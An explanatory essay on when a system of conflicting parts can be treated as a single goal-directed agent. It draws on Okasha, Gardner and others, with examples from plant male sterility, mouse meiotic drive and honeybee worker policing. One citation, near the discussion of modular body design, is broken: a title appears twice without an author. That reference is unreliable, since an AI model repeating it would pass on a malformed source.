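# When a system made of many parts can be treated as a single agent, and how conflict between the parts undermines this

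## What it means to treat a system as an agent

Biologists often explain a living thing by a goal. They say, for example, that a cactus has spines to keep animals from eating it, so that it can survive. The goal is shorthand for an evolutionary history in which cacti with better protection left more descendants. People explain many other complicated things in the same way. They say that an ant colony moves to find a drier nest, a married couple is saving for a car, a court wants to rein in the police, or a chatbot is trying to please its user. All of these have parts that can work against each other. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, argues that such explanations work only where the parts serve a single overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose.

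An agent is any system whose behaviour or traits we can explain and predict by attributing goals to it, whether or not it has a mind. A goal explanation accounts for what a system does, or why it has a trait, by a goal that the behaviour or trait serves. Okasha uses the example of a cactus in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Robert Wilson explains in his review of the book that we treat the plant as an agent that aims to survive across the generations, and the spines as its strategy. A part is a component that can affect what the whole does, such as a gene, a worker bee, a spouse or a program.

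A part's interest, in the technical sense used here, is the outcome that selection, training or its own motives dispose it to bring about. This may have little to do with the part's welfare. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they bleed internally and die soon afterwards. Males that experimenters kept away from females lived longer. Selection has still favoured this behaviour because it increases fitness, the expected success in leaving descendants or copies. Two parts have a conflict of interest when an outcome that is better for one is worse for the other.

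### The intentional stance

The best-known account of treating a system as an agent is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. To take this stance towards a thing is to credit it with beliefs and desires, assume that it acts sensibly in the light of them, and predict its behaviour accordingly. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) sets it beside the two other stances that Dennett distinguished. In the physical stance, we predict behaviour from the physical facts, and in the design stance, from what things are for. One could in principle predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in the chip or from the code. A human opponent instead supposes that the program wants to win and has noticed her undefended queen, so she expects to lose the queen. On Dennett's view, she is entitled to talk this way because it helps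 her predict and explain what the program does, and she need not believe in any further purpose inside the machine.

Evolutionary biologists use the same language for behaviour that selection has shaped. They say, for example, that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she knows that they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. As Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, "goal" here refers to what the behaviour evolved to achieve and leaves open what goes on in the animal's brain. The two are easy to confuse in predatory *Portia* spiders, which make long detours around obstacles, lose sight of their prey on the way, and seem to survey the ground before they set off. Experiments found no planning. The spider follows a rule of thumb, moving at each moment according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision. A biologist who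 said that the spider planned its route would be wrong about its nervous system, but could still correctly say that the detour serves the goal of catching prey.

A second possible confusion is about whether the agent is the organism or evolution itself. People treat evolution as an agent when they say that nature designed the eye. In Wilson's summary, Okasha finds that treating evolved organisms as agents is well grounded, but that treating the evolutionary process as one often goes too far. One reason is that an agent with a goal picks the best option open to it, and Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness. Whether it has produced a well-adapted trait in a particular case is an empirical question.

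Some philosophers distrust the habit of treating things as agents. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) recounts an exchange between Peter Godfrey-Smith and Dennett. Godfrey-Smith called the picture of little agents with agendas a trap. He said it was useful in some contexts, but tended to mislead on foundational questions and was hard to give up once one had started. Dennett replied that he had looked through Godfrey-Smith's book for "a parade of Bad Examples" and found none. Bourrat and Barron offer one. In the 1960s the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards claimed that animals behave in certain ways for the good of their group or species, and critics objected that he had ignored what was happening to the individuals. If the critics were right, he attributed the goal to the wrong agent.

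### Real agents and useful descriptions

Calling an organism an agent can be a literal claim, that organisms really have agency and biology ought to study it. It can also be a practical claim, that biologists understand organisms better when they treat them as agents, whether or not organisms really are agents. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Okasha insists on distinguishing these claims and is skeptical of the literal one. He says "agency" very often looks like a fancy synonym for the familiar ability of organisms to respond differently in different circumstances.

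The biologist Sonia Sultan defends the literal claim. With Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh, she defines biological agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities as conditions change. The definition does not require consciousness or intention, and a bacterium could meet it.

Bourrat and Barron make a related distinction. They leave open whether anything truly has goals and ask only whether a system is a candidate for having them. They imagine moving the system to a random place within its normal surroundings and ask whether it would keep itself going and reproduce. A free-living cell passes this test, and so does a beehive, which beekeepers routinely move. A human gene fails because it replicates only at particular places amid the cell's copying machinery, and a heart fails unless a surgeon reconnects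 it. The choice of surroundings is partly arbitrary, as they admit, and the result sometimes depends on it.

Goal explanations can be useful even for things that are poor candidates for having goals. "The heart is for pumping blood" is a good explanation, because the full mechanical account, with its fluid dynamics, muscle chemistry and nerves, would fill a book and is usually unnecessary. But the shortcut may fail outside the conditions in which people learned it, and they may forget that it is a shortcut.

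### The condition and its human model

The practical claim depends on unity of purpose. Okasha wrote in 2018, in a passage Wilson quotes, that an organism has this unity when "its different traits have evolved because of their contributions to a single overall goal". That goal is the organism's own fitness. Okasha adds that an organism without this unity is not agent-like. Biologists who treat it as an agent anyway will understand its traits less well than if they had not.

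Okasha argues that a goal requires unity and a function does not, because functions belong to traits while goals belong to whole organisms. A meerkat's alarm call has a function, but we ascribe noticing a predator and wanting the rest of the group to know about it to the whole animal. A biologist can assign a function to each of an animal's traits without asking whether those functions fit together, but once she describes what the animal is trying to achieve, she has assumed that they do.

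The model for this is the unity we take for granted in people, which Okasha divides into two components. A person's goals should support one another, or at least not plainly clash, and her actions should tend to further her goals. A man who saves all week for a house and gambles the savings away every Friday has conflicting goals. A man who wants to catch a train and knows the way, but walks in the other direction, has a coherent goal and acts against it. Everyone lapses like this now and then, but when the lapses are too many or too large, we can no longer say what the person believes, wants or is trying to do. Okasha cites work on this in the philosophy of action, including Christine Korsgaard's "Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency" (1989) and Kennett and Matthews's "The Unity and Disunity of Agency" (2003).

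Okasha's comparison with people is an analogy about language. He claims that whenever we say that something "wants" or "tries", we presuppose that it is close enough to undivided. Some biologists have suggested that conflict among a person's genes causes conflict in the person's mind, but Okasha takes no stand on that.

Treating a system as an agent presupposes that its behaviour serves a single goal. This presupposition fails for an ant that carries the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, a parasite that must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant forages normally by day, but every evening it climbs to the top of a blade of grass, clamps its jaws on the tip and stays there, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. Most of the ant's behaviour serves its own reproduction, but the climbing serves the fluke's, so a biologist cannot explain it by what the ant gains.

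Okasha treats such cases as exceptions. Organisms have evolved many ways of suppressing conflict among their genes and cells, and these work well enough that the assumption of a single goal is usually close to true. He therefore allows for some disunity, but Wilson objects that unity is a poor test if it comes in degrees. Nicholas Shea and other philosophers have since applied the unity condition to AI systems too.

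### A heater and a cooler in one room

An invented example shows how conflict between parts affects explanations of a system's behavior in terms of goals. A well-insulated room contains a heater and a cooler, each with its own thermostat. The heater can supply up to 2 kilowatts of heat and runs whenever the room is below 22 degrees. The cooler can remove up to 1.5 kilowatts and runs whenever the room is above 18 degrees. The two thermostat settings represent the interests of the parts.

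Between 18 and 22 degrees both machines run at full power. The heater adds half a kilowatt more than the cooler removes, so the room warms until it reaches 22. The heater's thermostat then switches it on and off so that it supplies 1.5 kilowatts on average, the same amount the cooler removes, and the temperature stays at 22.

A visitor who cannot see the machines might say that the room is trying to stay at 22 degrees. This theory correctly predicts that the room will return to 22 after being chilled to 19 or heated to 25, but it doesn't explain the electricity use. A system with only that goal would need almost no power in a well-insulated room, whereas this one continuously pumps 1.5 kilowatts of heat in and 1.5 kilowatts out.

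If the cooler is replaced with one that can remove 2.5 kilowatts, the room drops to 18 degrees and stays there, although nobody has touched either setting. If the two machines had exactly equal power, the room would stay at whatever temperature between 18 and 22 it started at, and there would be no goal to attribute. The visitor's theory can also fail with the original machines if someone opens a window and the room loses a further kilowatt. The 2-kilowatt heater alone would still hold the room at 22, but with the cooler also drawing heat out, the losses come to 2.5 kilowatts and the room falls to 18. The apparent goal of 22 degrees therefore depended on whether the heater could outdo the cooler under the conditions that day.

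Conflict differs from random error. Suppose one machine both heats and cools a room and is set to 20 degrees, but its thermometer is unsteady. The temperature wanders above and below 20, the errors roughly cancel over a day, and a better thermometer would end the wandering. A single goal, with some noise, is still the right explanation of the machine's behavior. Better thermometers would not stop the heater and the cooler from working against each other.

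Disagreement about facts is harder to tell apart from conflict. Suppose both machines are set to 20 degrees, but the heater's thermometer reads two degrees low and the cooler's reads two degrees high. The heater now runs until the room is really at 22, and the cooler until it is really at 18. From outside, this room behaves exactly like the first one, including the waste. Finding the difference requires an intervention, such as connecting both machines to the same accurate thermometer. If the thermometers were the problem, the waste stops and the room settles at 20, whereas nothing changes if the settings differ. Okasha points out that, for goal-directed processes of all kinds, what a process actually does heavily underdetermines which goal, if any, it is directed at.

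### What counts as success

The visitor's explanation was good enough for someone choosing a sweater, at least with the window shut, but useless to whoever pays for the electricity. The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner argues in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019) that scientific concepts are ultimately justified by their usefulness, and that the agent concept is useful for producing predictions biologists can test. He does not mind that the concept may be literally false of a cactus. Ecologists similarly sometimes treat the size of a rabbit population as a complex number, although no population contains an imaginary number of rabbits.

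The predictions come from the optimality approach in biology. A researcher works out which version of a trait would be best, derives how the best version should vary between individuals or species, and compares the result with data. To define "best", she must first specify the agent and its goal. She needs to believe only that the optimum is a guide to how the trait varies, even if no real animal has reached it. Gardner adds that people are good at solving problems about agents with goals, and that logical problems that stump most people become easy when restated in those terms.

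The choice of agent can change the prediction when an individual's interests differ from those of its social group, because a trait that is optimal for one need not be optimal for the other. In a group of clones the two optima coincide, so Gardner accepts either description. For example, a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium can count as an agent in its own right or as part of the whole body's response to infection. On this view, unity of purpose means in practice that treating either the parts or the whole as the agent gives the same prediction.

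Gardner presents this as a criticism of Okasha, who he thinks spends too long on whether organisms fit the description of an agent and too little on how biologists use the idea. Their positions are closer than this criticism suggests, because specifying when goal explanations will mislead is already making a claim about prediction. Gardner's essay also mostly asserts that the optimality approach has succeeded, and the evidence for that is in the studies that use it.

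James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and his colleague Richard Gawne also judge the idea of agency by its usefulness to research. In *Biological agency: a concept without a research program*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) find no empirical evidence that an agency perspective could advance experimental work. They argue that if an organism's goals are just the outcomes that past selection favoured, natural selection already explains them. If the goals are something more, there has to be some sign of them other than what the organism actually does, or the explanation is circular. Yeast cannot report its aims as people can. A reliable tendency towards some end state is not enough, because every animal tends reliably towards death and no biologist thinks that death is its goal. Saying that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing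 does not help either, because an experimenter can block a signalling molecule and see what happens, but has no corresponding way to block the goal.

Sultan answers in Quanta Magazine that the critics have misunderstood her. Her notion of agency describes the outcome of ordinary physical processes, and she regards the claim that it is widespread among organisms as a testable hypothesis. Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, complains that the critics "have tilted at a broad target", though he agrees that anyone who says agency can't be explained by mechanism or natural selection must meet a high standard of proof. Neither reply provides the missing research programme. The Quanta essay is favourable to the idea of agency but acknowledges that no theory yet exists that could support such a programme, and it lists how to measure agency among the open questions.

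The objection therefore weakens the literal claim much more than the practical one. DiFrisco and Gawne allow that some authors, including Okasha, use "agent" as an open metaphor for whatever natural selection acts on. They complain that this usage is nothing new and that the word misleads readers when nobody flags it as a metaphor. In one place they go further and say that once biologists have explained a process by its mechanism and its evolution, redescribing it in psychological terms adds nothing. Okasha would reply that a list of functions, one for each trait, leaves out whether the traits work towards the same end. Gardner would reply that many testable predictions come from the redescription. Both replies can be tested on particular systems. If the parts of a system have conflicting interests and the system still behaves as we would predict from a single goal, even when conditions change,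 then Okasha's condition is too strict.

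## Plants and mice whose genes have conflicting interests

In a patch of bladder campion, a common wild flower, some plants are hermaphrodites, which make both pollen and seeds, and others are females, which make only seeds. Females and hermaphrodites grow together in about 2 per cent of the genera of flowering plants, according to *Variation in plastid genomes in the gynodioecious species Silene vulgaris*. Losing the ability to have offspring through pollen cannot help a plant reproduce unless it bears many extra seeds. In most species with such females, the cause is in the mitochondria, the small bodies that supply a cell with energy and have some genes of their own. A mitochondrial gene can spread by making its plant sterile as a male.

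### How many extra seeds a female needs

A flowering plant nearly always inherits its mitochondria from its mother, through the ovule that becomes the seed, and not through pollen. The material a plant uses to make pollen therefore does not help its mitochondrial genes spread. Genes in the nucleus spread through both pollen and seeds.

Suppose each hermaphrodite in a large population bears 100 seeds and no plant fertilises itself. Every seed has one father, so an average hermaphrodite also fathers 100 seeds on other plants. Now suppose a mutation turns one plant into a female, which bears 100F seeds and fathers none.

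If the mutation is in the mitochondria, all 100F seeds inherit it. A hermaphrodite passes its mitochondria only to the 100 seeds it bears itself. Any increase in seeds (F greater than 1) is therefore enough for the mutation to spread.

If the mutation is in the nucleus, half of the female's seeds inherit it, or 50F seeds. A copy of a nuclear gene in a hermaphrodite is inherited by 50 of the seeds the plant bears and 50 of the seeds it fathers, or 100 altogether. The mutation therefore spreads only if F is greater than 2.

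A female that bears 130 seeds falls between the two thresholds. Its mitochondrial genes reach 130 seeds instead of 100, while each copy of its nuclear genes reaches 65 instead of 100. So selection on the mitochondrial genes favours the loss of pollen, and selection on the nuclear genes opposes it.

Botanists can use the gap between the thresholds to work out whether a sterility gene is nuclear or mitochondrial. *Widespread male sterility and trioecy in androdioecious Mercurialis annua* reports that in annual mercury, a weed, females on the Iberian Peninsula bear at most 1.12 times as many seeds as hermaphrodites. With so small a gain, a nuclear sterility gene could persist only if self-fertilised offspring did very badly, because selfed seeds would then add little to a hermaphrodite's reproductive success. In this plant, self-fertilised offspring do only somewhat worse than others. The researchers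 also found females among the offspring of all 64 crosses they analysed, including crosses in which neither parent was female, which ruled out a single dominant nuclear gene. They concluded that the sterility was mitochondrial.

The rule has exceptions. *Plantago species are emerging model organisms for functional genomics and stress biology* notes that in some plantains both nuclear and mitochondrial genes cause the sterility. In some conifers the mitochondria are inherited through the pollen instead, so by the same argument selection would favour mitochondrial genes that stop a tree from making seeds. Both male-sterile and female-sterile conifers exist, but *Paternal Inheritance of Mitochondrial DNA May Lead to Dioecy in Conifers* reports that nobody had studied whether the mitochondria were responsible.

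A conflict of interest does not always have a visible result. *No evidence for strong cytonuclear conflict over sex allocation* reports that finding for a flatworm in which each animal is both male and female. According to the paper, only one clear case is known in animals of mitochondria causing complete male sterility, in a fruit fly, and even there the mutation may simply be harmful.

### Genes that restore pollen

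The mitochondrial genes that cause sterility are often made from pieces of other mitochondrial genes. *Differentially Expressed Genes Shared by Two Distinct Cytoplasmic Male Sterility (CMS) Types* explains that the proteins these genes encode damage the mitochondria while pollen is developing. Some nuclear genes, called restorers of fertility, change how the sterility genes are expressed, so the plant makes pollen again.

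Restorers spread because restoring pollen gets them into more seeds. With the figures above, a copy of a nuclear gene in a female with 130 seeds is passed to 65 of them on average. If the gene restores the pollen, so that the plant again bears 100 seeds and fathers 100, the copy is passed to 100 seeds. The advantage grows as females become more common, because the remaining hermaphrodites father all the seeds. When half the plants are female, each hermaphrodite fathers 230 seeds on average, so a copy of one of its nuclear genes is passed to 50 of the seeds it bears and 115 of those it fathers, or 165 in total.

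A restorer gene that did not reduce the plant's fitness would spread until every plant had it, and the females would disappear. *Silene, a versatile model system* therefore lists reduced fitness from restorer genes among the conditions for females and hermaphrodites to persist together.

The sterility gene can persist in a population after the females have disappeared. If every plant has the matching restorer, which counteracts the gene, all the plants are hermaphrodites and the gene has no visible effect. It shows up only when someone crosses plants from different populations and some of the offspring inherit the sterilising mitochondria without the restorer. *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past* reports hidden male sterility in thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, which is normally hermaphroditic.

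### A driver in the house mouse

Genes in the nucleus can conflict with one another too. An animal has two copies of most of its genes and puts one of each pair into each egg or sperm, so a given copy normally reaches half of the offspring. A gene that reaches more than half is called a driver. The process is called meiotic drive, after meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm.

The t haplotype of the house mouse, a well-studied driver, is a block of genes on chromosome 17 that mice inherit together because parts of the chromosome are reversed. *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice* compares the mechanism to a poison and an antidote. At least four genes in the block make the poison, which disturbs the sperm's tails. Another makes the antidote, which stays inside the sperm that carry the t. The male's other sperm swim badly, so most of his offspring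 inherit the t. The t has lasted for about three million years.

A driver can spread even when it harms the animals that carry it. In a population of constant size, an average mouse leaves two offspring, and an ordinary gene copy reaches one of them. While a driver is rare, nearly every carrier has a single copy. Let k be the driver's share of a carrier's eggs or sperm, and let s be the fraction of offspring that a carrier loses because of it. A carrier then leaves 2(1−s) offspring, of which a fraction k inherit the driver. The driver spreads if

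2k(1−s) > 1.

If k is 0.9, the condition becomes 1.8(1−s) > 1, which holds when s is less than 4/9. A driver inherited by 90 per cent of its carriers' offspring could therefore spread even if those carriers had up to 44 per cent fewer offspring.

The calculation assumes that the gene drives in both sexes, but the t haplotype drives only in males. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that in laboratory crosses where only the father carried the t, 90 per cent of the offspring inherited it, within the range of 88 to 99 per cent that other researchers had found in wild mice. When only the mother carried it, 52 per cent did, close to an even chance. Taking 0.9 for males and 0.5 for females gives an average k of 0.7, which lowers the largest loss of fitness at which the driver could still spread from 44 to about 29 per cent.

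The condition also applies only while the driver is rare. Once the t is common, carriers mate with each other and some of their offspring inherit two copies, which kills them or makes them sterile, depending on the variant. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* reports that this keeps the proportion of carriers between zero and about 30 per cent, depending on the population. In the laboratory crosses, the father's advantage was also smaller when the mother carried the t. The t reached 79 per cent of the offspring instead of 90, and the researchers put the resulting gain in litter size at 8.3 per cent.

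### Whether the plant can have the goal

According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that male sterility cannot be a goal of the plant but can be a goal of the mitochondrial genes that cause it, because it increases their presence in later generations.

Okasha makes the same kind of argument about a fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Some males have an X chromosome with genes that kill sperm carrying a Y, so they produce far fewer viable sperm than other males. Their courtship still helps them reproduce, but the loss of sperm only helps that X chromosome spread. Okasha calls this a partial disunity of purpose.

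Wilson thinks that few organisms would meet a strict requirement of unity of purpose. A single trait that evolved for any reason other than the organism's own fitness would violate it, and drivers and similar genes are widespread.

Okasha does not intend the strict reading, but Wilson replies that if unity can be incomplete, we need not stop treating the plant as the agent when there is conflict. We treat people as agents even though they have mixed motives and put up with things they dislike. Likewise, one could say that the plant "tolerates" the sterility, or has decided on the whole to put up with it.

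This description is hard to refute, mainly because it predicts so little. A botanist who says that the plant tolerates its sterility cannot infer from this whether the gene responsible is in the mitochondria or the nucleus, or how many extra seeds the females should bear. She can keep the description if she finds no restorer, and can say that the plant has stopped tolerating the sterility if she finds one. Under the explanation in terms of genes, the number of seeds in annual mercury ruled out a nuclear cause. This explanation also predicts that restorers will be in the nucleus, and that crosses between populations will sometimes bring back a sterility that neither population shows.

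We could define "tolerates" more precisely by saying that a plant tolerates a sterility gene when restoring the pollen would do the plant more harm than good. This predicts that restorer genes that do more harm than good should fail to spread. But the good has to be measured by counting the seeds that the plant's nuclear genes reach, so "the plant" now means its nuclear genes. Explaining why the sterility arose also still requires the mitochondrial gene.

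Wilson is right that logic doesn't force the botanist to switch to a different agent. But if goal explanations should be judged by their predictions, as Gardner argues, she has a good reason to switch when she studies the pollen, and no such reason when she studies the roots. Wilson's point that unity comes in degrees is a strong objection to a single test that a whole organism passes or fails, but a much weaker objection to judging one trait at a time.

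### Which genes count as agents

Treating genes as agents raises the question of what counts as one gene. Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene" is all the copies of a gene variant, across however many bodies. Gardner criticises Okasha for adopting this view. Gardner and Ubeda (2017) instead treat each physical piece of DNA or RNA in one body as a separate agent.

The choice matters because an animal's two copies of a gene come from different parents. Suppose an animal can help its mother's other offspring, which have different fathers. The copy from its mother has an even chance of being in each of these half-siblings, and the copy from its father has none. Selection can therefore favour more help from the maternal copy than from the paternal one, even if their sequences are identical. Each copy comes from one parent, but the variant as a whole does not, so the variant cannot be the agent in this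 explanation.

On this view, a gene's goal is to maximise its inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness counts the offspring of the gene's carrier and of the animals the carrier affects, weighting each animal's offspring by how closely the gene is related to that animal. Two genes in one body conflict over a change if it would raise one gene's inclusive fitness and lower the other's.

Gardner and Ubeda sort these conflicts by whether the genes differ in where they came from, where they are going or what situation they are likely to be in. For each kind, they compare genes on a male animal's X chromosome with genes on his autosomes, the non-sex chromosomes. In each example, the male can take an action that harms him by an amount C and brings a benefit B. Selection on a gene favours the action if C/B is below a certain value.

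| Difference between the genes | What the male might do | Limit on C/B, autosomal gene | Limit on C/B, X-linked gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Help his mother's other offspring | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Destination | Care for his daughters | 1/2 | 1 |
| Situation | Display an ornament that attracts mates | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A male always gets his X chromosome from his mother, which is why the limit is higher for X-linked genes when he helps her other offspring. He also passes it to every daughter, but passes a given autosomal copy to only half of them. The ornament attracts predators to both sexes but helps only males. Two-thirds of all X chromosomes are in females, so an X-linked gene for the ornament will usually be in an animal that it endangers and doesn't help.

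In each row, the genes conflict only when C/B lies between the two limits. If C/B for helping a half-sibling is 0.1, selection on both kinds of gene favours helping, and if it is 0.9, selection on both opposes it. A biologist would be right to treat the male as a single agent in either case. Genes can therefore have different interests for millions of years and still produce behaviour that fits a single goal, provided that the animal seldom meets conditions in which those interests conflict.

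The t haplotype causes a destination conflict because it is passed to more of the offspring than the gene copies it competes with. Mitochondrial genes differ from nuclear genes in both origin and destination.

The right agent is less obvious in a case Wilson discusses. Worker fire ants with one variant of a gene called *Gp-9* kill queens without that variant, probably recognising them by smell. Gardner and Ubeda class the conflicts that such genes cause as situation conflicts, because other genes in the same body are less reliably associated with the trait that the behaviour favours. Wilson asks why we could not treat the worker as the agent, since the worker does the killing. That describes the behaviour fairly, but to explain why workers kill these particular queens, we still have to mention the gene.

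Wilson also suspects that genes count as unified only because the standard they have to meet is so low. Okasha accepts that a gene does not adjust its behaviour to circumstances as an animal does, and that it is an agent only in the sense that it has effects which evolved because they help it spread. This notion of agency requires very little, but it makes the seed thresholds easy to derive, and a more demanding notion would not have changed them.

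### The parliament of genes

Biologists do well by treating animals as agents with one goal, which is surprising if conflicts like these are common. The evolutionary biologist Egbert Leigh proposed an explanation he called the parliament of genes. A gene that spreads while harming the organism also harms most of the organism's other genes, so selection favours any of them that suppress it. These other genes are far more numerous, so a suppressor is likely to arise among them eventually.

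Scott and West (2019) tested this reasoning with mathematical models and simulations in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. They considered genes that spread by moving a trait away from the value that is best for the individual, as when an X chromosome biases the sex ratio of the offspring. In their basic model, such a "distorter" spreads under the same condition as the driver above, and a stronger distorter is passed to a larger share of the offspring but reduces its carrier's fitness more. They then added a gene elsewhere in the genome that suppresses the distorter but also reduces its carrier's fitness.

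Once the distorter has spread through the population, every animal loses some offspring to either the distortion or its suppression. The suppressor is inherited in the ordinary way, so it spreads if suppression causes the smaller loss. If suppression reduces an animal's offspring by 5 per cent, a distorter that reduces them by 3 per cent escapes suppression, while one that reduces them by 20 per cent does not. The surviving distorters are therefore those that do little harm. Stronger distorters also generally disappear faster.

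Scott and West then let the strength of the distorter evolve. Selection usually favors a slightly stronger version of a weak, unsuppressed distorter, because it gets into more offspring. The distorter's strength increases until the extra harm to its carriers cancels this gain. In most cases, this makes it strong enough that selection favors suppressing it, and the distorter dies out.

These results assume that a suppressor is always available, and in reality a population may have to wait a long time for the right mutation. Scott and West therefore considered how much of the genome gains from a given distortion. They use Leigh's word "cabal" for this part and write θ for its share of the genome. Distorters arise in the cabal and suppressors in the rest. If mutation produces the two at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over evolutionary time is roughly the full strength of a distorter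 multiplied by

θ/(1−θ).

Doubling the size of the genome, or its mutation rate, makes distorters arise twice as often but halves the time until a suppressor arises, so neither changes the average distortion. Real cabals are usually small. In human females, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4 per cent of the total, so the formula gives an average distortion of about 4 per cent of full strength. When the cabal approaches half of the genome, several distorters can be present at once, and the result depends on how they interact.

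Scott and West find support for the model in fruit flies. In most species with an X chromosome that biases the sex ratio, researchers have found suppressors on both the Y chromosome and the autosomes. In *Drosophila simulans*, populations with stronger distortion also have stronger suppression, and suppressors evolved in laboratory populations that carried a driving X. Crossing two species can separate a distorter from its suppressor and so produce a skewed sex ratio that neither parent species shows. Crosses between plant populations reveal hidden male sterility in much the same way. One known suppressor destroys the distorter's RNA, which probably reduces the fly's fitness very little.

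This evidence is good, but most of it concerns the sex ratio. Part of the result is also true by definition, because Scott and West identify the individual's interest with the interest of the majority of its genes, so a cabal can never exceed half of the genome. On their account, an organism has a single goal in roughly the way a country has a single policy, because the majority usually prevails. Their model fits well with cases where male sterility persists because restorer genes reduce fitness, since suppression fails to take over when it reduces fitness too much.

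### Conflict that suppressors do not remove

Scott and West's model does not cover the t haplotype, because it leaves out drivers that gain only by disabling rival sperm. These drivers do not benefit from changing the animal's traits. If one happens to make its carrier less fertile, selection on the driver favours reducing that harm, as does selection on every other gene. The conflict is over which gene copies get into the next generation. It does not change how the mouse feeds or nests, so a biologist studying those behaviours can still treat the mouse as having one goal.

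Even so, Leigh's general argument gives us reason to expect suppressors of the t, because the t kills some offspring and leaves others sterile. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* reports that genes which weaken its drive seem to be nearly absent from wild populations. Such genes have had three million years to evolve, so their apparent rarity is evidence against the view that the majority of genes will suppress every harmful minority.

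Sperm competition may also keep the t in check, because a male that carries it does badly when his sperm have to compete with another male's. Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, found that 47 per cent of 682 litters had more than one father, and that the t became rarer over four and a half years. This can work even if females cannot tell which males carry the t, as long as they mate with several.

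This protection depends on how the mice live. In *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements*, Schenkel, Patten and Ågren examine drivers that act in sperm and two other kinds of gene that eliminate their competitors. They show that mating systems, population structure and the replacement of lost offspring can reduce or remove the disadvantages that normally limit such genes. For example, if losing part of a litter lets a mother raise more of the survivors, the loss does less to hold a driver back.

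The paradox of the organism is the puzzle of why organisms seem to have a single purpose despite these conflicts. In *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) distinguish genes that distort transmission, such as the t haplotype, from genes that distort traits, such as a mitochondrial gene for male sterility. They argue that the way a selfish gene spreads often limits its success. The organism also benefits from fitness alignment, where what helps the whole often helps the part, and from mechanisms that enforce cooperation.

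The way bodies are built helps as well. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (2023)

 finds that a modular design greatly reduces the harm that conflict does to an organism. In a modular body, a change to one part has little effect on the others. Male sterility ruins a plant's pollen and leaves its roots and leaves working as before, which is why a goal explanation can fail for the pollen and still succeed for the rest of the plant.

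Some biologists would rather not describe these cases as conflict within an agent. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *The Paradox of the Organism*, a book that Ågren and Patten later edited, one contributor argues that "conflict" between levels of an organism is a metaphor, and that selfish parts such as cancer cells are better seen as separate from the organism. This would preserve the organism's unity by no longer counting the selfish parts as parts. It works better for a tumour than for mitochondria, because a plant cannot live without mitochondria.

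Patten and colleagues call for quantitative measures of internal conflict. Such measures would also help to answer Wilson, because the claim that unity comes in degrees is more useful if the degree can be measured. One candidate is the share of the genome that gains from a distortion, but this is a poor measure of the damage done. Mitochondria hold a tiny fraction of a plant's genes, but in the example of the female with 130 seeds, a single mitochondrial gene causes each nuclear gene copy to reach 35 per cent fewer seeds.

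## Insect colonies as single agents

In 1911 the entomologist William Morton Wheeler compared an ant colony to an animal's body. In a passage reprinted in *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, he likened the queen to an egg and the worker castes to tissues with different jobs. He saw no purpose in the colony beyond surviving until it could produce more colonies. Biologists call a colony of this kind a superorganism.

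Unlike the cells of a body, which are nearly all genetically identical, the workers in a beehive differ genetically and could have offspring of their own. A honeybee worker cannot mate, but she has ovaries, and an unfertilised egg develops into a male. Yet only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. Ratnieks explains in *Male Production* that the biologist Kirk Visscher arrived at this figure by setting up colonies in which the queen had two copies of a recessive gene for a pale body and had mated only with males of the normal colour. All of such a queen's sons are pale, but half of her workers' sons have the normal colour, so Visscher could estimate the workers' share by counting the normal-coloured males among thousands.

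### Why worker bees remove one another's eggs

Relatedness is the weight each relative gets in a calculation of inclusive fitness. For a worker bee, it is the share of her genes that the relative also carries through recent common descent. A worker has two copies of each gene, one from each parent, but a male has only one copy, from his mother, because he has no father.

A worker gives her son one of her two copies of each gene, so her relatedness to him is 0.5. Her brother, a son of the queen, has a 0.5 chance of carrying the copy she got from the queen and no chance of carrying the copy she got from her father, so her relatedness to him is the average of the two, 0.25.

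A worker bee's relatedness to her sister's son depends on whether the sisters have the same father. All of a male bee's sperm are genetically identical, so sisters with the same father inherit the same genes from him. The sister passes her father's copy of a gene to her son half the time. Otherwise she passes on the queen's copy, which has an even chance of matching the worker's. The nephew therefore carries half of the genes the worker got from her father and a quarter of those she got from the queen, an average of 0.375. If the fathers differ, he carries none of the genes she got from her father, and her relatedness to him is 0.125.

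If the queen mated with n males who fathered equal numbers of workers, the chance that another worker has the same father is 1/n. The average relatedness to another worker's son is then

0.125 + 0.25/n.

This is 0.375 if the queen mated once, 0.25 if she mated twice and 0.15 if she mated with ten males. Suppose the colony raises a fixed number of males, so that removing one egg makes room for another. A worker who removes another worker's egg and so makes room for one of the queen's gains 0.25 minus the figure above, which comes to

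0.125 − 0.25/n.

A worker gains from removing another worker's egg whenever the queen has mated with more than two males. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20, so each removal is worth at least 0.1 to the worker. Replacing one of the queen's sons with her own would be worth more, at 0.25. Selection therefore favours a worker who lays eggs and removes other workers' eggs, and if all the workers do this, hardly any of their eggs survive.

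Ratnieks and Visscher tested this prediction in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). They collected male eggs laid by queens and male eggs laid by workers in queenless colonies. They placed both kinds in neighbouring cells of a comb and put the comb into another hive, behind a grille that kept the queen out. Many eggs were gone within an hour. All 15 colonies discriminated against the workers' eggs.

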